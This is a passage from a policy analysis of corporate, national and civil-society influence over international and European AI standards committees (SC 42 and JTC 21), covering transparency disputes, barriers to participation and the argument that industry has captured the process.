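Headcounts are also a poor guide to who does the work. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert described hearing people from seven countries make the same point at a meeting, then learning that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, though a delegation head has to present the position that the country's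 committee agreed on.

### Who runs SC 42

Less is public about SC 42. JTC 1's list of SC 42 officers gives each officer's national body but not their employer, and the two can suggest quite different interests. The chair, Wael Diab, comes from the US national body. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) identifies him as a vice president at Futurewei Technologies, which is a research arm of the Chinese company Huawei. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025) records that the resolution creating the committee also appointed him, so he will have been chair for about ten years when his term ends in 2027. ISO expects chairs to set aside national positions, and nothing public suggests that he has favoured either country.

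Corporate Europe Observatory found that the convenors of SC 42's working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia, and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. It could identify the editors of seven ISO/IEC standards that JTC 21 was considering. Six of these editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. It also lists Marta Janczarski, who edited ISO/IEC 42001, as a Microsoft employee. Seven standards are too few to represent the whole committee, but they include some of the texts that matter most for European law.

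The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* may be the most detailed public source on the committee's ordinary experts. It names India's experts, usually with their employers, and notes who stayed involved. Of the first four experts listed for the foundational group, three had offered to help with standards on impact assessment or on auditing AI management systems and then stopped responding. Without these notes, the list would make India's participation look stronger than it was.

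Corporate Europe Observatory did not count the members of the American mirror committee, INCITS/AI, so measuring industry's share of that committee would require a separate study.

A standards body can publish its members' names and affiliations, as IEEE does for its *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC)*. The list includes several members from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Some members give their affiliation only as "Self", so the list does not reveal every interest.

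### The dispute over secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission to publish JTC 21's minutes and its experts' affiliations. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission described transparency as a key principle of standards bodies. But it also said that copyright and data protection prevented wide publication of the minutes, according to the European Ombudsman.

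The Commission itself may not know the experts' affiliations. Its officials can see on the internal platform which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs that person (European Commission). They have no official figures on whose interests are represented on the committee they oversee, which writes rules with legal effect.

The group complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press them for more openness, and made several non-binding suggestions.

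### What keeps safety researchers out

Time is probably the largest barrier to taking part, although membership fees are the most visible. CEN and CENELEC do not pay experts or cover their travel. Drafting and voting on a standard takes a median of 44 months, so a researcher who worked on one for a day a week would spend about 190 working days on it, most of a working year. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

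The EU pays four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standards work on every subject. The trade unions' share is €366,000. All four follow JTC 21, though the environmental group seems to do little more than monitor it, and none of them has a vote. An AI safety group fits none of the four categories, but the Commission has also funded some separate projects to help civil society take part.

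Secrecy is a particular problem for academics, whose careers depend on publishing. Experts may not disclose working drafts or the details of current discussions, so they cannot easily ask colleagues outside the committee to check a proposed test. They also assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions. They may reuse their own material only if doing so does not harm the use of the joint text (European Commission). Academics also get little credit for standards work.

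Outsiders often have to buy a standard before they can criticise it. Two non-profits won the 2024 court case on access to harmonised standards, and Fortuna (2024) reported that the ruling could hurt the standards bodies' business. But the Commission does not apply the ruling to drafts, so it does not help researchers who want to read a standard while it can still change.

*Inclusive AI governance*, a 2023 study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, examined the role of civil society groups in developing standards for the AI Act and recommended giving them more funding and support. The study is a qualitative policy analysis, so it helps explain why some groups don't take part but doesn't measure how many.

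Outside groups can take part in SC 42 as liaison organisations. ISO lists 29 of them, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. None has frontier AI safety as its main purpose.

### What safety organisations have contributed

A few safety groups take part anyway. In 2024 the AI Standards Lab, a small non-profit, published a catalogue of the sources of risk in general-purpose AI and measures against them. The researchers put it in the public domain so that committees could copy from it without permission. Koen Holtman of the lab also updated Pouget and colleagues' guide to the EU process. The guide is useful to newcomers because most of the official explanations are scattered across rulebooks.

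SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI developers' risk management, has worked on standards and company policies. James Gealy of SaferAI was second author of the study comparing frontier safety frameworks with risk standards.

Changes in a JTC 21 text are difficult to trace to either group because the working drafts are confidential and the published standards do not record who suggested each clause. The groups' influence could be considerable or close to zero. By contrast, anyone can follow how identity specialists' objections to MCP led to its new rule on access tokens, because that discussion was public.

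The dispute in JTC 21 over the definition of risk is the closest to a documented case on the European side. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody in SC 42 had challenged ISO's definition of risk until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. The Commission also found the definition unsuitable for the Act, but who objected first is not public.

Safety groups may get more for their effort by commenting on texts written outside the committees, such as NIST's drafts, but a committee may later write a standard on the same subject without their input.

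### Governments in the committees

The US government became more openly competitive about standards in 2025. In its July AI Action Plan, it told the State and Commerce Departments to use the country's position in standards bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". In its March 2026 presentation, NIST listed combating adversaries' growing influence as a goal and asked its audience to help form coalitions against "ill-founded work".

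The United States prefers standards led by industry, but it has only one vote in SC 42, so it depends on its experts, drafts and allies for influence. A coalition against "ill-founded work" could improve a weak draft, but it could also block a demanding one.

China's government and companies prepare together for international standards work. On 8 April 2026, a state standards institute brought more than 30 senior figures to Beijing to discuss international AI standards, according to *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China. Huawei, Alibaba and several other companies attended, along with officials from three government bodies, including the ministries for industry and commerce.

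China's national AI committee, also numbered SC42, held a three-day meeting in December 2025 with more than 400 attendees and 12 working groups (SESEC (2026)). Its priorities that year included benchmarks for evaluating large models. China could later propose such work internationally, as South Korea and Singapore did with their testing projects.

These meetings are evidence of organised effort but not of control. China has one vote in SC 42, and outsiders cannot tell how often other countries support China's proposals because the committee's ballots are not public. Corporate Europe Observatory found only four current representatives of Chinese companies in JTC 21, all from Huawei, compared with about a dozen from American companies.

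The EU has the strongest formal power, because it can refuse to cite a standard. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, found that the Commission has intervened to an exceptional degree for a standards process, especially in discussions on fundamental rights. They warn that this could damage the legitimacy of European standards, which rests partly on the independence of the bodies that write them. Their evidence includes ten interviews, mostly off the record, so readers cannot check some of the details.

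### The capture argument

Critics argue that companies have captured the process, so that rules meant to restrain them serve their interests instead. Companies pay people to attend for years, supply most of the known editors, and can argue the same point through several countries. They also often provide the first text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who has taken part in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies submit their internal policies because a standard close to those policies is easier for them to follow. An expert on both SC 42 and JTC 21 blamed industry lobbying for the number of ISO/IEC provisions that remain recommendations.

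Defenders of the system reply first that industry has the expertise. The European Commission rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups because they would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a good reason for giving companies seats, but not for letting consultants keep their clients secret. The argument is also weaker for frontier AI. Corporate Europe Observatory names Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google, Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm among the American companies in JTC 21, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A researcher at a government institute or a small non-profit may have tested several frontier models, which a company's standards specialist may never have done.

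Consensus rules protect minorities only when those minorities consist of countries. Just over a quarter of the voting countries can block an ISO standard, but the two civil society members among the 89 people on Britain's committee cannot block one unless they first persuade the rest of the committee. Blocking also tends to help whoever prefers no standard. Countries can block a weak test for dangerous capabilities, but they cannot use that power to get a strong one, and developers can continue as before in the meantime.

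The third reply, that public authorities can decline a bad standard, has the best evidence. The United States and large technology companies made a "big push" to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act, according to the expert on both committees, but the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. The US product safety commission has also rejected industry standards.

That safeguard can delay standards. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and late standards were one of the reasons lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay, though they offered no proof. The safeguard also works only if the authority has enough expertise to recognise a weak standard. The Commission used about a dozen officials to review JTC 21's drafts, but a benefits agency choosing a chatbot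 will have no comparable staff.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the capture argument. Companies have unusual power over a committee's starting point and what it leaves out, but they do not reliably control the outcome when a capable public authority checks it. The risk of capture is greatest where no such authority is involved, as with a voluntary certificate or the self-regulatory body that three frontier developers are planning. Publishing every expert's employer and every consultant's clients would let regulators and buyers see when seven national experts work for the same company, though it would not remove the companies' power.
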